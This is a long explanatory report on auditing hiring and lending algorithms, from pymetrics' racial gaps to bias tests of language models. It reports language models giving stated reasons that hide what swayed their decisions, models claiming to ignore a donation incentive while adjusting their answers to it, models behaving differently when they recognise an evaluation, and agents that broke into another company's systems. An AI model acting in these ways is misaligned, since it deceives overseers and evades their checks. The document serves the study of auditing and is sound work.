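Bommasani told Stanford University that "we definitely didn't expect" the gaps at pymetrics. His co-author Sarah Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she had thought the vendor would be an example of best practice. She guesses that the way people play the games acts as a proxy for race. One game uses balloons to measure appetite for risk, and people near the poverty line may treat risk differently from people who have never missed a meal. The current employees the models learned from were also probably not very diverse. Bana stresses that the study has no evidence about causes.

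The gaps were foreseeable, even if they came as a surprise. Pymetrics knew the four-fifths rule, had written its own software to apply it and had evidence that groups played its games differently. It may have been unable to measure the gap for a new job before launch, because the applicants hadn't played yet. But after a few hundred applications, it could have compared selection rates in minutes wherever it knew people's race. This was the yearly retest it had described to its auditors. Nobody has explained publicly why 82 positions showed adverse impact. Perhaps pymetrics skipped some retests, pooled the results, or replaced some of these models only after they had caused adverse impact.

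The gaps stayed hidden because outsiders generally lacked the decision records, not because the models were complex. Wilson and colleagues, who describe the models as interpretable, had access to the code and found that it did what pymetrics claimed. The later team found the gaps by counting decisions, which doesn't require understanding how the models work. Unlike other outsiders, it had a record of each decision with the position and, for many applicants, their race.

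Secrecy kept outsiders from doing this sooner, since an applicant sees only one result and researchers usually can't query hiring software without buying it. Employers had less excuse, since each could have checked its own jobs if it knew applicants' race. Bana's impression is that firms often don't know what their screening software does to their pool of applicants. She advises them to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage and see how those applicants perform, which would also show whether the software was rejecting good people.

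The later study was possible only because pymetrics volunteered its data. The agreement let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings. The company could also have had the paper describe any repairs it began, but the paper describes none. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about race. The worry is reasonable, because a vendor that does neither is much less likely to face such a study.

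## Do auditors need to see inside the model?

Auditors read pymetrics' code in 2020 and found that it worked as the company claimed. Researchers later counted its decisions and found large racial gaps, but they couldn't determine the cause from the counts. What an auditor needs to see therefore depends on the purpose of the audit, which may be to measure a gap, find its cause, check that a company's answers are true, or show that a fairer model was available.

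In practice, access depends largely on who the auditor is. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own staff typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors grey-box access, and independent researchers only black-box access. Access therefore tends to be most limited for the auditors with the least reason to protect the company.

### Measuring a gap

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor gains from each of three resources. Access is how much of the model's internal workings the auditor can see, and data is the number of queries the auditor can submit. Compute is the size of the auditor's own neural network, called a probe, which turns what the auditor sees into a verdict. They measured the probe's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

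To test whether probes could measure gaps in how classifiers treat different groups, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. Each classifier took five inputs, one of which gave a person's group, and passed them through three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 values to produce a raw score and a yes-or-no prediction. During training, the researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gaps varied widely. They trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they knew, then tested the probes on 253 others.

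With the least access, a probe saw only the predictions. The next level added the raw score, and further levels added the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Probes saw between 4 and 100 queries and had between 500 and 200,000 parameters. The table shows how much each resource reduced the average error in the estimated gap, where 0.01 is one percentage point:

| Resource increased | Reduction in error |
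|---|---|
| Queries, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Size of the probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Access mattered so little because a gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs. Suppose an auditor without a probe counts approvals among 50 people from each group, and the model approves about half of each. The estimated gap will be off by about 8 percentage points on average. Increasing the total from 100 queries to about 180 would reduce that error to 6 points, an improvement similar to what full access provided in the experiment.

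The result for compute is harder to apply. The probes were trained on more than a thousand classifiers with known gaps, which a real auditor doesn't have. The classifiers were also tiny, with fewer than 900 parameters each, and invented data with five inputs can't reproduce all the ways real applicants differ. But the finding about access follows from the definition of a gap, so it should hold for larger models if the auditor can submit realistic cases.

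Realistic cases can be hard to get. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and the other predicting who in New York had public health insurance. With large samples, tables counting right and wrong predictions for each group were enough to measure gaps between groups accurately, even with small random errors added to protect privacy. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to compare how the Dutch childcare benefit algorithm had treated men and women, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

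An auditor can learn more from individual records than from tables, but records can also mislead. When Zaccour and colleagues queried a model with one important input missing, they could seriously underestimate a large gap. Artificial records, which software generates to resemble real ones, were worse. They made existing gaps look smaller, and those generated by one well-known method never showed a gap. Auditors should be wary of a company that offers artificial records in place of real ones, even to protect privacy.

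### Raw scores and early stopping

An auditor who can submit only a few thousand queries will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested a way to do this. The auditor sets a limit on the gap, here 5 percentage points, and after each query compares two explanations of the results so far: the best-fitting one with a gap above the limit and the best-fitting one with a gap within it. If the results are at least 16 times as likely under the first, the auditor reports a violation. If they are at least 4.75 times as likely under the second, the auditor clears the model. Otherwise the auditor continues, up to 4,000 queries.

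The researchers applied this to models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared the results for men and women. The table gives the average number of queries for two of the models:

| Dataset | True gap | Seeing predictions | Seeing probabilities | Seeing raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census data | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, a common benchmark | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

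Seeing a model's scores can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, because a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show how close the decision was. An auditor who sees only predictions has to treat someone the model narrowly rejected the same as someone it rejected by a wide margin.

This can't fully explain the fall from 2,349 queries to 708, however. The raw score, or logit, is the number that a model converts into a probability $p$, and anyone who knows $p$ can convert it back:

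$$\text{logit} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An auditor who sees logits therefore has no more information than one who sees probabilities, yet seeing probabilities saved only 8% of the queries in the same test. Most of the saving from logits must come from a change in what the auditor tests. The auditor now compares the groups' average logits and applies a separate limit chosen for that scale. Logits also spread out probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 are less than two percentage points apart, but their logits are 3.9 and 6.2.

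Two groups can have different average logits and still be approved at the same rate. Suppose a model approves everyone with a logit above 0. Half of the men score 3 and half score −1, while half of the women score 1 and half score −1. The average is 1 for men and 0 for women, but the model approves half of each group. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat the logit test as a stand-in for a test of decisions. An auditor could use it to quickly choose which models to examine, then count decisions before accusing anyone.

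Raw scores didn't help with every measure of fairness. When the auditor looked only at people who actually earned more than $50,000, the test that used predictions cleared the California model after an average of 2,711 queries, but the test that used raw scores typically reached no verdict. On the Adult data, the gap by this measure was 7.5 points, which is fairly close to the limit, and the auditor usually reached no verdict whatever kind of access it had.

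Stopping early can also leave a violation undetected. In the test that averaged 2,349 queries, the auditor found the violation in 15 of 20 runs and reached no verdict in the other five. An auditor who used all 4,000 queries found it every time.

### Finding the cause

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is biased. Explanations built from inputs and outputs alone, like other after-the-fact explanations, often misidentify what caused a decision. The auditor also can't tell whether a fault lies in the model or in a filter placed before or after it.

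White-box access can provide evidence that queries can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to users' politics. Queries can produce only examples in which it did or didn't. If nobody can tell from the chatbot's internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that it won't tailor its answers. An auditor could search a hiring model's internal values for applicants' sex in the same way. Finding it would prove less than not finding it, because a model can carry information that doesn't affect its decisions. To learn whether the information affects them, the auditor would have to change the internal values and see whether the decisions change.

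Much of the evidence Casper and colleagues cite concerns dangers other than unfairness, such as rare inputs that make a language model produce harmful text. An auditor searching for one such input among an enormous number has good reason to want internal access. Because a racial gap that affects ordinary applicants shows up in ordinary queries, the experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that black-box access is often enough to measure it. The experiment didn't cover models that mistreat a small group nobody has thought to test. The argument for more access is stronger there, because such mistreatment resembles a rare failure.

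Outside-the-box access has often been more useful than white-box access for finding causes. The health-care software that passed over sick black patients predicted costs accurately. An auditor could have examined every parameter without finding a fault, but a single line of documentation naming cost as the target would have pointed to the problem. The IRS study also relied on the agency's data. Casper and colleagues add that internal records can show why developers chose one design over another and how they responded to problems in their own tests. White-box access is likely to be more useful when records are missing, or when a network has combined several harmless-looking inputs into a proxy.

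*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives practical reasons for making black-box access the minimum. Findings from querying a system are certainly true of that system, whereas a flaw in its training data may never affect a decision. The same test works on competing products and on retrained versions of a model. An auditor can also run it before launch without learning trade secrets. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, who wrote the paper, accept that querying a system can't show what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Cen also worked on the experiment with 1,650 classifiers, so the two works don't support black-box access fully independently.

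Companies resist giving more access partly because they fear leaks. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest that auditors could develop an analysis on a mock model, then have it run on the real model without being able to copy that model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already see sensitive records under legal duties of confidentiality.

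Working on site doesn't guarantee much access, though. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

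### Checking that the answers are true

A company can make its model look fairer than it is, in which case even a perfect measurement of the model's answers will mislead the auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance. They also cite two discrepancies that outsiders noticed at Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had given them, and critics pointed out that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of it. Both discrepancies may have been accidental, but an auditor has to be able to detect both errors and deception.

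Goyal and colleagues tested this with 1,500 more small classifiers. The probe received some genuine responses and some that were not the model's real answer to the query, and had to tell them apart. The researchers scored it by AUC, here the chance that the probe finds a false answer more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing would give 0.50. These are averages over all numbers of queries and sizes of probe:

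| What the auditor sees | Gain in AUC | Resulting AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | – | 0.50 |
| Raw score as well | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Last hidden layer as well | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Middle hidden layer as well | about 0 | 0.64 |
| First hidden layer as well | 0.05 | 0.69 |

With predictions alone, the auditor did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A yes or no alone doesn't show which query it answers. The first hidden layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. When the auditor saw more than predictions, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely did.

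This result supports Casper and colleagues better than the experiment on measuring gaps did, although the classifiers were again tiny and the data invented. A test with an average AUC of 0.69 would rarely prove that a particular answer is false, but a suspicious pattern across hundreds of answers could justify a closer investigation. Internal values help only if they come from the model that decides real cases. A company could prove that they do with cryptographic commitments like those Kroll and his co-authors proposed for secret rules. However, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues observe that cryptographic checks need the company's cooperation and have yet to be adopted.

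Auditors can do more on their own by collecting evidence that the company doesn't control. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend gathering real cases with known answers, then checking whether the company's answers are as accurate as a competent model's should be. The auditor has to keep the cases private because, as the researchers prove, comparing answers with a public dataset offers no protection against a company determined to mislead.

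Even private cases aren't always enough. With enough of them, the auditor in one set of tests could detect hidden unfairness in a model that judged whether people in photographs were smiling. On harder tasks, including predicting who had a job, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 cases, the most tested. Honest models also make many mistakes on such tasks, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of deception. Hiring and lending are probably closer to the harder tasks, because nobody can predict very accurately who will do well in a job or repay a loan.

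A company can also change its model once an audit ends, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want auditing to continue after the first check. Decisions reported by real applicants would be particularly useful because an auditor could compare them with the answers the company gave during the audit.

With a language model, an auditor may also want to know whether the model's own statements are true. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a lie if a model instructed to deceive got a question wrong that it otherwise answered correctly. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the probes' AUC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with access to that one layer reached an AUC of 0.92 after training on 100 conversations, while a probe without access to any hidden layers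 reached 0.90 even with 3,000.

The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and training on more conversations often made the problem slightly worse. An auditor who asks a hiring model whether an applicant's sex affected its decision therefore shouldn't put much trust in a probe trained on other kinds of lies.

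### Showing that a fairer model was available

In a US employment case about disparate impact, proving that a gap exists is only the first step. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes what usually follows. The employer can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need. To win, the applicant must then prove that the employer could have met the same need with a less discriminatory alternative, without undue hardship.

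Most models probably have an alternative of this kind because, as Rudin argues, many different models can be almost equally accurate. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find one.

An applicant would struggle to do the same. Training a comparable model takes computing power and a lot of data, and starting from the company's own model would help. Companies call their models and data trade secrets, and judges have been reluctant to make them share either.

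Cen and colleagues propose that the applicant show that a fairer model exists without building it. For any given gap, there is a lowest error that a model of a certain size can achieve with a certain amount of training data. These lowest errors form a curve known as the Pareto frontier. If a company's model lies above the curve, the company could reduce the gap without making the model less accurate. Tracing the curve for a large model would normally require training many large models, so the method traces it for small ones and extrapolates with a formula:

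$$\text{lowest error} = C + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{a}{D^{\beta}} + g(\text{gap})$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $g$ is a curve whose shape depends on the setting. The other letters are constants that the applicant estimates from the small models. A larger model or more data lowers every point on the curve by the same amount, so small models can reveal the curve's shape.

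Suppose the best small models have an error of 0.50 with a gap of 10 points and 0.46 with a gap of 20. The formula predicts that these errors would be 0.06 lower at the company's scale, or 0.44 and 0.40. If the company's model has a gap of 20 points and an error of 0.45, the company could have halved the gap and made the model slightly more accurate. If the error is 0.40, the model is already on the curve, and reducing the gap would make it less accurate.

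The applicant doesn't need to see inside the company's model, or even query it, for this. The company would have to disclose the model's size, the amount of training data and a small sample of that data. The applicant would also need test data, but both sides should already have used some to establish the model's gap and its usefulness to the business.

The formula has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues say an applicant could estimate them from as few as seven good small models. They used far more in their own experiment, testing 100 settings three times each on 10,000 invented examples. The formula matched the results closely but not perfectly, and more than one set of constants fitted well, which makes predictions about a much larger model uncertain. They describe the method as cautious because fairer models may exist than the ones it finds, but this holds only if the formula's assumptions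 are roughly true of the company's model. They can't say whether courts would accept such evidence, but they think it could at least support a request for more data or access.

A fairer alternative may also stop being fairer when new people apply. Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Laufer and co-authors showing that a model may be less discriminatory only on the data used to find it. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model showed a new bias in its pilot, which illustrates the risk of relying on one set of data.

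*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) recounts an argument by Black and co-authors that firms should have to conduct a reasonable search for fairer models, since many equally good models are likely to exist. This seems sensible because the firm already has the data, the computers and the model. But Cen and colleagues want applicants to be able to check the result. Pymetrics' own search for fairer models didn't prevent the gaps that outsiders later found.

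## Do a language model's stated reasons show what moved its decision?

An employer can now give a large language model a résumé and a job advert, ask whether to interview the applicant, and receive a decision with a paragraph of reasons. This saves the work of training a model on past hiring decisions, but investigators lose a method they have relied on elsewhere. The researchers who studied the IRS could change the target and watch the racial gap reverse. A general-purpose language model has no hiring target to change, because its developer trained it to produce useful text, not to predict who will do well in a particular job.

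Free text also makes a model's decisions harder to test. An investigator can switch the fixed entries on a form one at a time, but a résumé can reveal race or sex through a name, a college, a club or a choice of words, so nobody can list in advance everything the model might respond to.

Unlike most earlier software, language models can produce text that explains how they reached an answer. This text is called stated reasoning, or the chain of thought. If it were reliable, an applicant could read why she was rejected, and an auditor could find the cause of a gap between groups without examining the model's internal workings. But a model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its output, and fluent, plausible reasons can leave out something that affected the decision. Researchers can check the reasons by changing one detail of an application. If changing the name repeatedly turns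 rejections into interviews and the reasons never mention the name, the reasons are incomplete.

### Instructions that work only in simple tests

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this check to hiring. They began with simple tests like those in earlier research. A model read a real résumé under a name that suggested a black or white man or woman, then decided whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring. With these instructions, the gaps between groups almost disappeared.

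The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The instructions against bias stayed in place, but interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

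Wherever a gap appeared, the models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those phrases.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that an employer would struggle to predict. When the prompt included Meta's details and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons before deciding, but adding the top 10% rule brought bias back. Asking for reasons is therefore a poor remedy. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also found that, across 18 models, asking for a written rationale reduced bias in some and increased it in others.

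Deleting names didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often, and changing the demographic details flipped its decision on 63 résumés. The researchers found no mention of race or sex in its reasoning about any of the 63, only neutral-sounding justifications.

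### Neutralising race and sex inside a model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias from inside. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Some patterns in these numbers track race or sex. With white-box access to four open models, the researchers located the patterns and cancelled them:

1. They ran the model on invented cases in which the people differed by race, and averaged its internal values for each group at every layer.
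2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and divided each difference by how much that value normally varies. After scaling to a length of 1, the result is a direction that runs from one group toward the other.
3. They measured where each group's average lies along this direction and took the midpoint.
4. While the model read a real application, they moved its internal values along the direction to the midpoint, at every layer and for every piece of text. They did the same for sex.

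If $v$ is the list of internal values, $u$ is the direction and $b$ is the midpoint, the corrected list for one attribute is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The product $v \cdot u$ measures how far along the direction an application lies. Suppose the average is 5 for white applicants and 1 for black applicants, which makes the midpoint 3. The correction lowers an application at 4.6 by 1.6 and raises one at 1.2 by 1.8, so both end up at 3. The rest of the information in the list doesn't change.

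After the correction, gaps in the realistic tests were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. It also shrank the gap between colleges, although the researchers had built the correction from cases that didn't mention colleges. This suggests the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations. The side effects were modest, with scores on a general-knowledge test falling by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

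Altering the models' internal values altered their decisions, which is much better evidence about cause than anything the models wrote. But most employers rent a commercial model and can't edit its internal values. Someone also has to decide which attributes to neutralise, and Karvonen and Marks compared only black with white candidates and men with women. The commercial and open models they tested are now old.

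### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

Auditors are especially likely to overlook factors in free text. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors, using only black-box access. Their method has four main steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones. A language model reads three from each group and suggests factors that might sway a decision. It doesn't see any decisions.
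2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes it. Another model rejects factors whose versions also differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains itself. The researchers count the pairs in which its decision flipped.
4. A further model reads the explanations for the flipped decisions. If more than 30% of them cite the factor as a justification, the method drops it, since the model has been open about it.

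Only the pairs in which the model's answer changes help measure a factor's effect. Suppose a model judges 1,000 loan applications, each with and without the factor, and gives the same answer to both versions of 940. Of the other 60, it approves 45 only with the factor and 15 only without it, so the factor has raised the approval rate by 3 percentage points. If the factor had no effect, the answers would change in each direction about equally often, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 tries. The researchers also required stronger evidence of an effect when they tested more factors.

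They applied the method to seven models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. All date from 2025. Each model made hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, based on 1,336, 2,500 and 1,500 applications respectively. The table gives some of the effects that the models mostly failed to mention:

| Task | Model | Version favoured | Effect on acceptance rate |
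|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Woman | 5.1 points |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Better Spanish | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Better English | 4.8 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 points |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Woman | 6.0 points |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Name that doesn't sound white | 5.8 points |

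An explanation can mislead without containing a false figure, as the effect of religion on loan decisions shows. The two versions of each loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (about 93 extra approvals in 2,500 pairs), but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair, both explanations discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application and as outweighed by good credit when it approved it. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would have had no reason to doubt it.

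As in the earlier hiring tests, every effect of sex that the models didn't mention favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The effects were smaller than the 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found, perhaps because the models always had to give reasons before deciding.

Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, Grok often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the method counts as a mention. If background did affect the decision, calling it irrelevant is more misleading than not mentioning it, so the method probably misses some of the worst explanations.

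The team tested the method by secretly instructing a model to favour or penalise certain factors. The method detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and always got the direction right. In another 40 cases where the model stated its bias openly, the method never reported the bias as hidden. However, about a third of the effects reported for the seven models have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. The method can also find only factors that the language model in the first step suggests, and its hiring tests covered only one job, in software engineering.

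### Systematic effects and unfair ones

Arcuschin and colleagues use the word "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. They leave users of the method to judge which shifts are unfair, which a statistical test can't do. For example, an employer hiring someone to write to customers could reasonably prefer a well-written application. If a model favors such applications but its explanation omits writing quality, the explanation is incomplete, but the preference may still be fair.

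Formal writing is much harder to justify as a reason to approve a loan. A lender that trains its own model on repayment can check whether formal applicants repay more often. Nobody trained Gemma to predict repayment, so its preference for formal writing lacks that support. Formality and fluent English could also be proxies for national origin or education. A lender that found this effect should probably remove it unless it had separate evidence that formality mattered.

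The preference for Spanish in hiring is harder to judge, since speaking another language is a skill. But the job description didn't call for any language skills, and a follow-up test suggested that the model was responding to ethnicity or culture as well as to knowledge of a second language.

Effects that favour women and minorities treat equally qualified people unequally, and no employer chose these effects. Some readers may welcome them, given how often people have discriminated against these groups. But an employer that wants to widen its pool of applicants can do so openly and lawfully, and it gains little from a hidden preference that disappears when someone rewords the prompt.

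### When the reasons themselves are unequal

Stated reasons can also harm applicants, because applicants act on them. US mortgage lenders must report why they deny an application, using nine standard codes for problems such as too much debt or a poor credit history. Someone who wants to reapply will try to fix whatever the lender cited.

In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues gave four small open language models 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They presented each application twice, once with its actual neighbourhood and once with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area and with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances stayed the same. All four models were older and much weaker than current commercial ones.

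Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods but 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white ones. The fourth model, from Mistral, denied the two versions almost equally often. But when it denied both, it listed significantly more reasons for the minority version in 12 of 15 comparisons, a difference that an audit counting only approvals would have missed.

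The differences in the number of reasons were small. Llama's largest gap was an average of 2.46 reasons against 2.27, or about one extra reason for every five applicants. The kind of reason may matter more, because the code "Other" gives an applicant nothing to correct or contest. When the team told the models to ignore the neighbourhood or to avoid discrimination, the gap in denials didn't consistently shrink, and the models' use of "Other" became more unequal.

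### Misleading reasons in newer models

More recent models can still give reasons that hide what influenced them, though the best evidence concerns moral preferences, not race or sex. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and a lower one to a bad cause. In other runs, the user reversed the rule. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so a model that ignored the donation would send it to the good cause half the time.

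Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%. In its reasoning, Gemini often acknowledged adjusting the estimate. Claude models often claimed to ignore the bet but kept revising the number until it fell on the good side.

Companies often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, but an auditor who reads the full text may not get a more candid account. The team checked both for Claude Opus 4.8 and found the full text less candid. In it, the model almost never acknowledged the bet's influence, and it made claims to be honest that the summaries sometimes left out.

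The giraffe experiment undermines the hope that better models will automatically give complete reasons, though it doesn't show that these models hide racial bias. An employer that relies on a model's explanations still needs to test them against the model's decisions.

### Tests that disagree

Whether an audit finds bias, and against whom, depends partly on which models it covers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in names typical of black or white Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model released since then either showed no significant gap or favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

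Whether a model favours men or women can depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet recommended paying her less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) also found that all five of the older models they tested estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for men. Much of that gap came from wording they had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they used the same wording for both, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that the direction of bias also depends on the protected group, with language models favouring female and black candidates but penalising disabled ones.

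The format of a test may also matter. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had 14 models assess appeals for financial help. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when they compared appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't find it, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests.

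In the same experiment, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about as much as the largest difference between groups, and possibly more. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore give some of them a small advantage that comparisons by race or sex would not explain.

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten existing bias tests on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight tests detected bias about sex and occupations. The other two mostly drew neutral answers, probably because developers have trained models to respond neutrally to such obvious tests. Models mostly favoured women when a test forced a choice between candidates, but tended to follow traditional stereotypes when writing freely.

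The eight tests produced different rankings of which models were most biased. Agreement among the rankings was 0.07, on a scale where identical rankings would score 1 and eight random rankings would average about 0.12. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so some of the differences could have been noise. But the rankings still differed for six weaker models whose abilities varied widely, which suggests that the tests measure different things. A buyer can't rely on the score from one such test to choose the fairest model.

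Random variation also makes commercial models harder to audit. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests in which GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 572 CVs from 0 to 100. Neither model's scores changed significantly with an applicant's sex, ethnicity or origin, but scores for the same CV varied between runs. In a typical run, about 1.5 of the five people on Luna's usual shortlist lost their places, and about 0.9 of the five on Sol's did. Variation this large could hide a small bias. The team detected effects of less than half a point in JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, largely because its scores hardly varied.

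Variation between runs also limits any explanation of a decision. If a second run on the same CV would have put an applicant on the shortlist, reasons that refer only to her CV can't fully explain why the first run left her off.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results may also look better than behavior in ordinary use if models can recognize a test. Betley and colleagues checked this by repeating the donation experiment with a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The bias fell in almost every model, nearly disappearing in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversing in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an earlier experiment with small open models, *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that prompts resembling a gender-bias test made models choose "they" more often and "he" less often.

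A model can easily recognise paired applications when it sees them together. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under names that suggested different races, and later asked what the request had been for. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they had ranked every such set as a tie. They also tied every set in which the applicants differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties were not necessarily an attempt to look fair. A tie is a sensible answer when applications are identical, but it is little evidence of how a model would choose between real candidates.

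Auditors can disguise a test by giving each name a different application and rotating the names so that no group gets stronger applications overall. When Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among people appealing for help, the racial gap was $36 in obvious tests and $121 in disguised ones. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguise seems to have worked, since models volunteered that they were looking at a fairness test only 2% of the time. When given a list of possible purposes instead, models picked fairness testing for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of sets with no difference in race or sex. A model's statements about its own situation, like its statements about its reasons, can depend heavily on how someone asks.

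The disguised tests still showed no significant gaps between groups, which is reassuring about the newer models. But Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts that didn't describe a company's culture or demand the top 10%, the kinds of detail that made bias reappear in 2025. An employer can test for this with the prompt it actually uses, by altering one detail in copies of past applications and mixing the copies with ordinary ones. It should run each version several times and judge the model by its decisions rather than by the reasons it gives.

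## Do required audits find unfairness, and who is liable when they do not?

An employer may prefer not to test its hiring software, because a bad result could help an applicant who sues. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require such tests, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

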